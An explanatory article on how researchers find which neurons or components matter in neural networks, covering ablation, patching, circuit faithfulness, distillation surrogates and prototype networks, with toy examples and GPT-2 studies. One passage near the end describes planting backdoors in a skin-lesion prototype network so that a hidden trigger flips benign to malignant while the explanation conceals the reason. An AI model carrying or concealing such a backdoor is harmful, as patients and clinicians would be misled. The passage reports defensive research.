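# Methods for identifying which neurons or components matter in neural network explanations

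## What it means for a neuron to matter

A neural network uses a sequence of layers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum to get a new list. Each position in such a list is a neuron, and the number it holds for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody decides what any particular neuron should do.

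Researchers who want to explain an output therefore have to work out the neurons' roles afterwards, and in a large network they can look closely at only a few. In 1986, David Rumelhart and his co-authors could check what their early networks had learned by inspecting every weight and activation, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). Networks later became too large to inspect by hand. Methods for identifying important neurons narrow the search, and can also help repair a network. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, traced a face-recognition model's biased predictions about Black women to a few units and reduced the disparity by switching those units off, without retraining.

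### Neurons, feature maps and attention heads

Image classifiers are often convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records one activation at each location. These activations form a grid called a feature map. They all come from the same weights, so it makes sense to treat the whole map as one unit. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "neuron" to mean either a single unit in an ordinary layer or a whole feature map in a convolutional layer.

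Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer adds to that vector through an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several attention heads, each of which carries information from some token positions to others. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer hidden list, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and projects the result back to the original width. The entries of the hidden list are the block's neurons. After the last layer, the model assigns every possible next token a score, called its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often use as a test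 case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

A component is a part of the network that a researcher can score or remove, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole block. Neurons are not always the most natural choice, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

### Four choices behind the word "matters"

"This neuron matters" is not yet a claim that anyone could check. Mueller and colleagues express the importance of a component z as a difference between two runs of the network on the same input x:

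effect of z = m(x, with z at z₁) − m(x, with z set to z₂)

Here z₁ is the normal activation of z on input x, z₂ is the value the researcher replaces it with, and m is the behaviour metric, the number whose change defines importance. To compute the difference, the researcher must choose the metric, the input and the replacement value, and decide whether z is one neuron or several. Changing any of these choices can make an important neuron unimportant.

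Whether a neuron matters depends partly on the metric. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John have gone to a store and John is handing somebody a drink, the name to predict is "Mary". The paper used two measures of this behaviour. The logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", had a mean of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the probability of the right name averaged 49%. If a neuron raises the logits of both names by the same amount, removing it lowers the probability of "Mary" but leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the neuron matters when measured by probability but not by logit difference. The results can differ even more when the metrics measure different aspects of performance. In the face-recognition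 case, switching off the units behind the disparity reduced overall accuracy only slightly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, even holds that the metric defines the task.

Whether a neuron matters depends on which inputs are considered. These may be a single sentence, a few hundred sentences built on one template, or every input the network could receive. A neuron may have no effect on the output for one image but determine the label of another. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call an explanation local if it holds on a finite set of known inputs and global if it holds on all possible ones. Nearly all experimental results are local in this sense, including averages over a large dataset, which is easy to forget once a neuron has a name such as "the plural neuron".

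The replacement value is usually zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on another chosen input. Zero and the average are used for ablation, which is meant to remove information about the input. Copying an activation from another input is called patching. The choice of replacement can change which components matter, even when the model, the original input and the list of candidate components stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the replacement activations come from "The Louvre is in", the test finds the components that handle the landmark. If they come from an Italian version of the original sentence, the landmark is unchanged, and the test finds the components that keep track of the language.

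The choice between testing a neuron alone and testing it in a set causes the most trouble in practice. Wang and colleagues removed the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time and found that the model could still do the task without any one of them, except the block in the first layer. When they removed all the blocks after the first layer together, the model could no longer do the task at all. They also found attention heads, which they called backup heads, that copy the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so have been removed. Testing components like these one at a time understates their importance, and more data does not correct the error.

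### A network with four neurons

A network small enough to work out by hand has both kinds of trouble in it. Its output is

y = min(1, a + b) + c × d

where a, b, c and d are the activations of four neurons. On the input to be explained all four equal 1, so y = 1 + 1 = 2. Ablating a neuron sets it to 0.

Neurons a and b are redundant because either one is enough to bring the first term to its maximum of 1. Neurons c and d are useless without each other, since their product is 0 if either is 0. For activations of 0 and 1, the first term is a logical OR, the second is a logical AND, and the output is their sum.

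In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a toy model with this same structure and argue that any mechanism inside a language model can be built from AND, OR and addition. That is a strong claim, and real activations are rarely as clean as 0 and 1. But they found all three patterns in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, where they studied the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Cutting one connection into an AND did about as much damage as cutting two, while cutting one into an OR did almost none. The ORs mostly joined heads that perform the same function, as expected of backups, and the ANDs joined heads with different functions.

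### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of neurons can matter to a behaviour in two ways. The set is sufficient if the behaviour remains when everything outside the set is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when only the set is ablated. Neither property implies the other.

Both come in degrees, and researchers measure them with a pair of ratios. Let C be a circuit, meaning a small set of components, with the connections between them, that someone proposes as the source of the behaviour. Let M be the whole network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, state the ratios as follows:

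Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness(C) = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In these formulas, m(C) is the metric when only the circuit is left intact, m(M without C) is the metric when only the circuit is ablated, m(M) is the metric for the untouched network, and m(∅) is the metric when every component is ablated. Each is an average over the chosen inputs. The formulas subtract m(∅) because a fully ablated network may still get a non-zero score, which should not be credited to the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that remains when the circuit is ablated, so lower is better.

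In the four-neuron network, with y itself as the metric, m(M) = 2 and m(∅) = 0. Keeping only {a, c, d} gives y = 2, so faithfulness is 1 and the set is sufficient. But the set is not complete. Ablating it leaves b, which still brings the first term to 1, so completeness is 1/2 instead of the ideal 0. The set {a, b, c} is complete but not sufficient. Ablating it leaves only d, and y falls to 0, so completeness is 0, but keeping only a, b and c gives y = 1 and a faithfulness of 1/2. Only the full set of four neurons passes both tests.

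Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the smallest faithful circuit needs every input to an AND but only one input to each OR, while the smallest complete circuit needs every input to an OR but only one to each AND. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore discard redundant neurons, and which of them it keeps is arbitrary, since {b, c, d} does exactly as well as {a, c, d}. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that in real models, too, many different circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness.

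The ratios can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two heads that push the logit difference in the wrong direction. A circuit that omits such heads can outperform the full model and have a faithfulness above 1, which is a sign that the circuit is incomplete, not that it is a better explanation.

Papers use "necessary" and "sufficient" differently, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats necessity and completeness as the same thing and measures them by the accuracy that remains after the circuit is removed. Adolfi and colleagues reserve "necessary" for neurons that belong to every minimal sufficient circuit, which in the small network are c and d but not a or b. Heimersheim and Nanda call activations sufficient if copying them into a run on a different input restores a behaviour. This is a weaker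 requirement than producing the behaviour alone, because the activation of a neuron late in the network already reflects everything that fed into it.

### How many sets there are

One can try all 16 possible sets of four neurons, but Inception-v3, an image classifier that Ghorbani and Zou used in their experiments, has 17,216 filters before its final layer. They note that when people study individual neurons in such networks, it is "typically not clear which ones to investigate".

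Testing every filter alone takes 17,216 ablations, each with its own run over a batch of images. That is laborious but feasible. Testing every pair takes about 148 million. For sets of 20 filters the number is

17,216! / (20! × 17,196!) ≈ 2 × 10⁶⁶

and a computer that checked a billion sets per second would need more than 10⁴⁹ years. Picking sets at random is no way out either. When Ghorbani and Zou removed 20 random filters, the accuracy of Inception-v3 did not change.

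Adolfi and colleagues show that there are limits to how far a cleverer algorithm could improve on this enumeration. One problem they study is to find, for a given network and input, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on that input, if one exists. Many variants of this problem are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Restricting the problem to networks with few layers does not remove the difficulty, and for many variants no known efficient algorithm guarantees even an approximate solution. These are worst-case results for multi-layer perceptrons, and a trained network may well be easier than the worst case.

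They also identify a more modest, tractable goal, which is to find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it. The other neurons may not be needed. All four neurons of the small network, with c marked as the breaking point, would qualify, even though the circuit needs only one of a and b.

Most methods score each neuron individually and keep the highest-scoring ones, which replaces a search over sets of neurons with a sort. Arora and colleagues choose their circuits this way, as do Cao and colleagues when they choose the neurons that feed a given target. The drawback is that a single number has to summarize everything a neuron does in combination with others.

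### Three questions an explanation can answer

Everything so far concerns a neuron's effect on the output, but a neuron can also be judged by its effect on other neurons. Cao and colleagues take a target neuron, collect the image patches that activate it most strongly, and look for the neurons in the previous layer whose removal would change that collection the most. These may not be the neurons with the largest effect on the output, since a neuron may strongly affect a target that later layers barely use.

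Measuring each component's effect on the output does not reveal how the components are connected. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A, B and C, with C as the output. In one, A influences C only through B. In the other, A influences C directly, and B takes input from A and boosts or dampens the result. Replacing whole components one at a time has the same effects in both arrangements, so distinguishing them requires intervening separately on the connection from A to C.

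The remaining question is how inputs map to outputs, whatever the individual neurons do. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) includes both a network's inner workings and its input-output mapping under interpretability. Several of the forms of explanation it lists, such as if-then rules or similar examples, can describe the mapping without mentioning hidden units. Such an explanation can be correct without showing which neurons matter. Suppose that in the small network a and b always take the same value, either 0 or 1. A second network with one neuron in place of the pair then gives the same y on every input. Comparing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two networks, even though a is dispensable in the first and the neuron that replaces the pair is not dispensable in the second.

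## Distillation and prototypes as explanations of the input-output mapping

Distillation and prototype networks both explain how inputs map to outputs without requiring anyone to choose which neurons to examine. Distillation trains a second, simpler model to give the same outputs as the network. A prototype network is a classifier whose last steps compare the input with stored examples, and this comparison is also the explanation. People with no background in machine learning can read the results of either method, but neither method identifies which neurons matter in an already trained network.

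### Training a surrogate

Distillation began as a way to save computing power. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) traces it to a 2006 paper on replacing a large ensemble of models with a single small one. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. When the aim is explanation, researchers choose a student that people can read, such as a decision tree or a weighted sum of the inputs, and call it a surrogate.

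To build a surrogate, they collect a set of inputs, run the network on each one, and fit the surrogate to the network's answers instead of the true labels. If f is the network, g the surrogate and D the distribution the inputs come from, the aim is to minimize

error(g) = P[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D

The surrogate's fidelity is 1 minus this error. Fidelity differs from accuracy because reproducing the network's mistakes raises a surrogate's fidelity but lowers its accuracy. Fidelity depends on D, so a surrogate that agrees with the network on sharp photographs may disagree with it on blurred ones.

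A global surrogate covers every input the network might receive. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed TREPAN, an early algorithm for building one, in the mid-1990s. It grows a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input that ends in a prediction. Few training examples reach the lower branches, so TREPAN generates artificial inputs that would reach them and uses the network to label these inputs.

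A local surrogate approximates the network only near one input. The best-known example is LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as regions of an image or words of a text, and makes many copies of the input with random parts missing. It then runs the network on the copies and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the output from the parts present. A part with a large weight counts as important. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) object that LIME needs a new model for every region of interest and explains the network's behaviour only through first-order changes, meaning the separate effect of each part.

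The four-neuron network, y = min(1, a + b) + c × d, shows what first-order effects leave out. Suppose that a, b, c and d simply copy four on-off inputs, x₁ to x₄. The weighted sum that best fits all 16 combinations of inputs, by least squares, is

ŷ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) / 2

The surrogate gives all four inputs the same weight, although either x₁ or x₂ is enough on its own, while x₃ and x₄ have an effect only together. It gives the correct value of 2 when all four inputs are on, but it is right for only 8 of the 16 combinations. LIME counts copies more heavily the closer they are to the original input, which would shift weight toward x₃ and x₄, but no weights can reproduce an OR or an AND exactly.

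A decision tree can reproduce the network's outputs exactly. One such tree first checks x₁, checks x₂ only if x₁ is off, and then checks x₃ and x₄. When all four inputs are on, this tree skips x₂. A tree that starts with x₂ is equally faithful but skips x₁ on the same input. The choice between them is as arbitrary as the choice between the smallest sufficient sets {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. Both trees describe inputs, and their results apply to the neurons only because each neuron in this example copies one input, which the trees don't show.

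### A soft decision tree, step by step

Frosst and Hinton turned to surrogates because they doubted that anyone could explain a classification by working out what individual hidden units do. The effect of one unit depends on all the others in its layer, so its role is hard to determine. They instead trained a tree to reproduce the network's input-output function in a model that "works in a completely different way".

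Each inner node i of their tree has a filter wᵢ, with one weight for every pixel, and a bias bᵢ. The probability that an image x goes to the right at that node is

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x · wᵢ + bᵢ))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how close the decisions come to a plain yes or no. The tree is "soft" because an image goes both ways with some probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching the leaf at its end. Each leaf has one fixed distribution over the possible classes, for example mostly "3" with some "8", and this distribution is the same for every image.

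Ordinary tree-building algorithms choose one split at a time, but Frosst and Hinton fix the tree's depth in advance and train all the filters and leaves together by gradient descent. The training loss compares each leaf's distribution with a target distribution and gives more weight to leaves that the image is likely to reach. For distillation, the target combines the true label with the network's predicted probabilities for all the classes. These probabilities contain information that the label lacks, such as that a particular 3 looks a little like an 8.

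The tree also needs a penalty to train well, because without one, some nodes sent nearly every image the same way and stopped learning. The penalty pushes each node to send about half its images in each direction. Its strength halves with each level of depth, because a node near the bottom may handle only two classes that occur in unequal numbers.

To classify an image, the tree uses the leaf with the highest path probability. The explanation is the list of filters on the path to that leaf, with the direction taken at each. In a tree of depth 8, the list has about eight filters, which can be displayed as pictures. In a smaller tree trained on handwritten digits, one of the lowest filters separates 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have to include every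 filter in the tree.

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), numerical descriptions of capital letters, and positions from the game Connect Four, where the task is to predict the result. The figures are accuracies on test data.

| Data | Tree trained on labels alone | Tree distilled from a network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
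| Connect Four | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Capital letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (an ensemble) |

Distillation helped every time. On the digits it closed about half the gap between the tree and the network, but on the letters only 3 of almost 18 points.

These accuracies limit the tree's possible fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network, but don't measure it directly. On the digits, the network is wrong for 0.79% of the test images and the distilled tree for 3.24%, so they must disagree on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the images. On the letters, they must disagree at least 14.9% of the time. When they disagree, the path through the tree explains an answer that the network did not give. Frosst and Hinton avoid this problem by using the tree in place of the network. This is sensible when every decision needs a reason, but the tree is then a readable classifier that a network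 helped to train, and its paths explain only its own decisions.

High accuracy can also hide disagreement between a student and its teacher. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, cites a study of distilled models for computer code in which accuracy-based evaluation missed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62%. Surrogates can also vary between runs, and Boix-Adserà cites two studies in which distillation needed a significant amount of data before it consistently produced the same surrogate.

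### Why a perfect surrogate cannot rank the neurons

Better training might remove all of these faults, but even a surrogate that agrees with the network on every possible input cannot show which neurons matter.

1. The procedure that trains the surrogate receives inputs and the network's outputs on them, and nothing else.
2. If two networks give the same output on every input, they supply the same training data, so the procedure produces the same surrogate for both.
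3. Two networks that give the same output on every input can differ in which neurons matter.
4. Any ranking of neurons that someone derives from the surrogate alone will therefore be the same for both networks, and it will be wrong for at least one of them.

Like the merging of neurons a and b, the following numerical example illustrates the third step. Networks A and B both take an input x of 0 or greater. Network A has one hidden neuron, with activation x and an output weight of 2. Network B has two hidden neurons, each with activation x and an output weight of 1. Both networks compute 2x, so the surrogate 2x fits both perfectly. Removing one hidden neuron reduces the output to 0 in A and to x in B, so one neuron accounts for all of the output in A but half of it in B.

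The surrogate also does not limit how much removing a neuron can change the output. A third network with two neurons, whose output weights are 5 and −3, would also compute 2x. Removing the first neuron leaves −3x, and removing the second leaves 5x. More data or a more expressive surrogate would not help, because all three networks would still produce identical data.

Wang generalizes this point by describing distillation as a lossy projection. Distillation makes the student match the teacher on some observable properties, but we cannot assume it matches on others unless someone has trained for them or tested them. Wang focuses mainly on properties such as calibration and safety, but the same reasoning applies to internal activations.

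Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the model's. A soft decision tree that perfectly reproduced the network's outputs would be behaviourally faithful, but it could not be explanatorily faithful because it has no counterpart to the network's layers. By these definitions, the faithfulness ratio for circuits is also behavioural, because it compares outputs. But a circuit consists of the network's own components, so testing its outputs tests named neurons or heads, which testing a surrogate's outputs does not do.

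The argument shows that networks with equal outputs can differ inside, but not that trained networks often do. If training always produced the same internal solution for the same function, outputs would be a good guide to neurons. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform almost equally well on a task while relying on different features or structures. This makes a single internal solution unlikely. But models with equal accuracy can still give different answers to particular inputs, so looking inside a student trained to match its teacher is more informative.

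### GPT-2 and its distilled student

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, did this for GPT-2 and a publicly available student, DistilGPT2. The teacher has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and the student has 6 layers and 82 million. The main task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The metric was the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt.

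To find the circuit in each model, they removed attention heads and MLP blocks by replacing their activations with averages from corrupted prompts. They kept the components whose removal lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. With only its circuit intact, each model kept about 80% of its logit difference. With only the circuit removed, the difference fell from 6.12 to −0.28 in GPT-2 and from 3.75 to −0.31 in DistilGPT2. (Haskins and Adams call the first result completeness and the second faithfulness, which reverses the definitions that Arora and colleagues use.)

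They then compared heads that play the same role in the two models. The figures show how much the logit difference changed when they removed each head.

| Role of the attention head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items in the text | −27.83% | no matching head |
| Detects the numbers | −33.18% | −87.73% |
| Moves the numbers to the final position | −41.64% | −72.83% |
| Works out the next number | −34.94% | −77.57% |

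In the student, one role has disappeared and the others depend far more heavily on single heads. One of the student's MLP blocks resembles two neighbouring blocks in the teacher, which Haskins and Adams interpret as a merger. Another teacher block, which pushes the output toward the last number in the prompt (the wrong answer), has no close match in the student. A ranking of DistilGPT2's components would therefore be a poor guide to the ranking in GPT-2.

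Haskins and Adams found that students relied more on individual components than their teachers did in three pairs of models. The average damage from ablating components was about four times as large in DistilGPT2 as in GPT-2, and more than twice as large in the students of BERT and Llama as in their teachers. They attribute this to the students having fewer parameters, and so fewer components that can take over for an ablated one, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. If they are right, ablating an important component in the teacher may cause only a small drop in performance because a backup takes over.

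DistilGPT2 also falls well short of reproducing GPT-2's outputs. Its logit difference on the number task is little more than half of GPT-2's. On the Mary-and-John task it averages −0.29, against 3.26 for GPT-2, so it tends to give the wrong name a higher logit. Some of the internal differences may therefore accompany differences in output. DistilGPT2 also has half as many layers, so it could not have copied GPT-2's arrangement exactly. The study shows that training on a teacher's outputs does not preserve how the teacher divides computation among its components, but it cannot show how much the internals would differ if the outputs matched perfectly.

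Haskins and Adams also propose a single score for how well two models align internally. They give each component an influence between 0 and 1, based on the effect of ablating it, and match every component in the teacher with the most similar one in the student. The score is the average over the matched pairs of

similarity × (1 − difference in influence)

On the number task, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.95 and the BERT pair 0.89, although BERT and its student were closer in performance. Haskins and Adams conclude that a small performance gap does not reliably indicate similar internals. The conclusion is reasonable, but the score is a coarse measure. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, still scored 0.77. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.94 on a version of the task with number words, which DistilGPT2 gets wrong on average. The highest scores, about 0.98, were for an 8-billion-parameter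 Llama model and a student that its developers made by cutting layers out of the teacher before distilling it. That student may resemble its teacher because it started with the teacher's weights, regardless of how much the teacher's outputs contributed.

### Distillation that uses the internals

The argument against surrogates assumes that the training procedure sees only inputs and outputs. Boix-Adserà drops this assumption and gives the distillation algorithm the network's weights as well. The algorithm relies on what the paper calls the linear representation property. Let φ(x) be the list of activations of the network's neurons on input x, and let g(x) be some intermediate result, such as whether x₁ is off and x₂ is on. The property holds for g if there are fixed weights w, not too large, such that

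w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x

A person could then read the intermediate result off the activations with a weighted sum. For a decision tree, the intermediate results are the combinations of conditions along each path from the root. Boix-Adserà proves that if a network implicitly computes a small tree over on-off inputs, and all these combinations can be read off its activations in this way, an algorithm can recover the tree. When every combination of inputs is equally likely, the algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the tree. The best earlier algorithm for that case, which could only run the network on chosen inputs, needs time that grows faster than any polynomial.

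Boix-Adserà also extracted trees from networks that had learned to compute a decision tree. These are favourable cases, since many networks compute functions that no small tree can match. Even when the method works, it still produces a tree over the inputs. The weights w don't necessarily identify the neurons that hold each condition, because they need not be unique. In network B, for example, the first neuron's activation, the second's, and their average all equal x. A neuron can also hold information that later layers never use.

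Some attribution methods train a more readable surrogate for each MLP block. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) instead keeps the student an ordinary language model and trains some of its attention heads to behave like particular heads in the teacher. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 and 3 billion. The two tasks were tracking which object is in which box and inferring what a character in a story believes.

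They first located the attention heads that matter in the teacher. For each relevant head in the student, they then chose the teacher head whose ablation had the most similar effect, measured against the student's normal performance. They trained only those student heads, using a loss that rewards both correct answers and similarity between the matched heads, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely two heads match in which inputs they represent as similar. It works even when their activations have different lengths.

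On the box task, the 3-billion-parameter student started at 72% accuracy. Training all its parameters on the teacher's outputs raised this to 78%, and training only the selected heads on outputs raised it to 77%. Adding the similarity reward raised accuracy to 82%, close to the teacher's 85%. When Wadhwa and colleagues matched the heads at random, accuracy fell to 63%, so the gain depended on which heads were matched. The gains on the belief task were smaller. The student reached 65%, compared with 63% when all its parameters were trained on outputs. The teacher scored 76%.

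Their measurements inside the 1-billion-parameter student are more useful for judging the argument about surrogates than the comparison of GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, because the same student was trained both with and without the similarity reward. Training the selected heads on outputs alone raised accuracy from 68% to 73%, but raised the average similarity between matched heads only from 0.37 to 0.41. With the similarity reward, average similarity reached 0.71. That increase is expected because the training rewarded similarity, but Wadhwa and colleagues also used patching to measure each head's causal effect, which the loss did not reward. The rank correlation between the effects of student heads and those of the matching teacher heads rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with outputs alone, and to 0.55 with the similarity reward.

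Training on outputs therefore improved the student's answers without making it work much more like the teacher. Aligning their internals required a loss computed on those internals, and even then they matched only partly. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires access to the teacher's activations and an already identified circuit. Circuit distillation can transfer knowledge of which heads matter, but another method has to identify those heads first.

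### Classification by comparison with prototypes

A surrogate can disagree with the network it explains. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by making the explanation part of the classifier. Its prototype network, ProtoPNet, identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored parts of training photographs. For example, the explanation can be that the bird's head looks like the head of a particular red-bellied woodpecker in a training photograph.

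The first stage is a feature extractor made up of the convolutional layers of a standard image classifier and two small added layers. For a bird photograph, it outputs a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. The vectors have 128, 256 or 512 numbers, and each corresponds to a patch of the photograph.

The second stage compares these vectors with the prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. There are 10 prototypes for each of the 200 bird species in the data, or 2,000 in all. If d is the distance between a patch's vector and prototype j, the similarity is

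log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. The similarity is close to 0 when the two vectors are far apart and rises as they approach each other. The network computes it for all 49 patches and keeps only the highest value, sⱼ, which indicates how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the photograph.

The last stage is a weighted sum. The score for species k is

scoreₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ × sⱼ

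and the species with the highest score is the prediction. In one example from the paper, a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing.

Training has three phases. The first adjusts the feature extractor and the prototypes together. The loss penalizes wrong answers, pulls each training photograph toward at least one prototype of its own species, and pushes it away from prototypes of other species. The second phase, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, so every prototype has a picture to go with it. The third phase adjusts the final weights and drives those that connect a prototype to other species toward 0, so that the network relies less on reasoning by exclusion.

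Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the original network, using photographs cropped to the bird. The ProtoPNet version was more accurate for two networks, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate for the other four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Single ProtoPNet versions reached 76% to 80% accuracy. Adding up the scores of three versions raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to read.

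Each prototype's importance can be computed exactly at ProtoPNet's last layer. Setting the similarity of prototype j to 0 lowers the score of species k by wₖⱼ × sⱼ, whatever the other prototypes do. A simple ranking loses no information here because the score is a sum, with no ORs or ANDs. This is not always true of the predicted label, for which two near-duplicate prototypes can be as redundant as a and b.

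None of this applies to the feature extractor, which can be more than a hundred layers deep. The final weights show that the woodpecker's head counted for more than its wing, but not which neurons in the earlier layers made the two heads similar. Finding those neurons requires the same methods as in any other network.

### What the pictures leave open

Readers can infer more from the prototype pictures than the network's arithmetic supports. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) demonstrated this in *Birds look like cars* with ProtoViT, a more recent prototype network for recognizing birds. They repeated the projection step with photographs of cars, replacing each stored prototype with the closest vector they could find among parts of the cars. The network then identified bird species with 85% accuracy, while its explanations compared parts of birds with parts of cars.

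A likely reason is that the closest car vectors were close enough to the originals for the final layer to keep working. Chen and colleagues had proved for ProtoPNet that projection leaves confident, correct predictions unchanged as long as it moves the prototypes only a short distance. That condition concerns distances between vectors, so a patch can satisfy it without looking like a bird. The weighted sum in the manipulated network is still exact, but the inference from close vectors to similar-looking pictures fails. People make that inference without noticing when the prototypes are birds, which Baniecki and Biecek attribute to visual confirmation bias.

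They also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, which they used to classify skin lesions. A hidden trigger in the image changes the prediction from benign to malignant. In one version of the attack, the network still shows its original explanation, and in another it shows a misleading one that hides the reason for the change. An attacker has to interfere with the training data or the training process, so the result matters more for models from untrusted suppliers than for prototype networks trained honestly.

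Honestly trained prototype networks also have problems. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on these networks, reports that a similarity score does not show whether the network matched two patches by shape, colour or texture. It cites a study that found a clear mismatch between human and model judgements of similarity. In an example from that study, a network gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that people may find dissimilar. Other papers in the survey found prototypes that show only background, prototypes that duplicate each other, and pictures that do not line up with the part of the image that produced the score.

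Researchers have mostly responded with new designs. One represents each prototype by several patches, so that a person can see what they have in common. PIP-Net adds a training phase meant to keep patches that look different to people from having similar vectors. LucidPPN treats colour separately, so that its contribution is visible. Other systems let people delete misleading prototypes or retrain the network on human preferences. Elhadri and colleagues regard these as partial remedies. For example, viewers must still judge what the several patches have in common, and LucidPPN does not separate shape from texture. All these changes are meant to make the vectors match human perception more closely, but none explains how the feature extractor computes the vectors.

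### Where the methods are useful

These limits matter less for questions about the input-output mapping itself. In the Connect Four tree, the first filter separates games with pieces near the edges from those with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton treat this as a discovery about the game, and its value does not depend on how the original network reached its answers. Similarly, a birdwatcher who knows nothing about convolutional layers can dispute a prototype explanation if, for example, it matches a wing to a patch of sky.

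Surrogates also work when only the developer can inspect the network. Vidal and Ferry note that explanations produced after training may require only querying the model. An auditor who cannot ablate neurons in a commercial system can still train a surrogate by sending it inputs and reading its answers.

Neither method searches through sets of neurons, but both require someone to choose the size of the explanation. Frosst and Hinton fixed the depth of their tree before training, and Chen and colleagues fixed the number of prototypes at 10 per species. Elhadri and colleagues found no established way to set the number of prototypes. A small number is easier to read, but a larger number lets the network learn more meaningful prototypes.

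## Importance as the effect of removing or replacing a neuron

The most direct way to test whether a neuron in a trained network matters is to remove it and see what changes. The neuron's ablation score is the drop in the behaviour metric when only that neuron is removed, usually averaged over many inputs. A score near 0 means removing the neuron barely changes the metric, and a negative score means the network does better without it.

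In the four-neuron network, y = min(1, a + b) + c × d, with all four neurons at 1 and y itself as the metric, setting neurons to 0 gives these scores:

| Ablated | y | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | 2 | 0 |
| b alone | 2 | 0 |
| c alone | 1 | 1 |
| d alone | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| c and d | 1 | 1 |

Ranking by single scores puts c and d first and a and b last, with scores of 0, although removing a and b together lowers y as much as removing c and d together. The single scores of a and b add up to 0 and those of c and d add up to 2, but each pair has a joint effect of 1. The four scores add up to 2, the value of y, only because these two errors cancel.

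These scores apply to only one input. Averaged over all 16 combinations of on and off, each of the four neurons scores 1/4. Removing a changes the output only when a is on and b is off, and removing c changes it only when c and d are both on. Each condition holds in 4 of the 16 combinations. Using more inputs helps here because a and b sometimes differ. If they always had the same value, a would score 0 on every input.

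### What to put in the neuron's place

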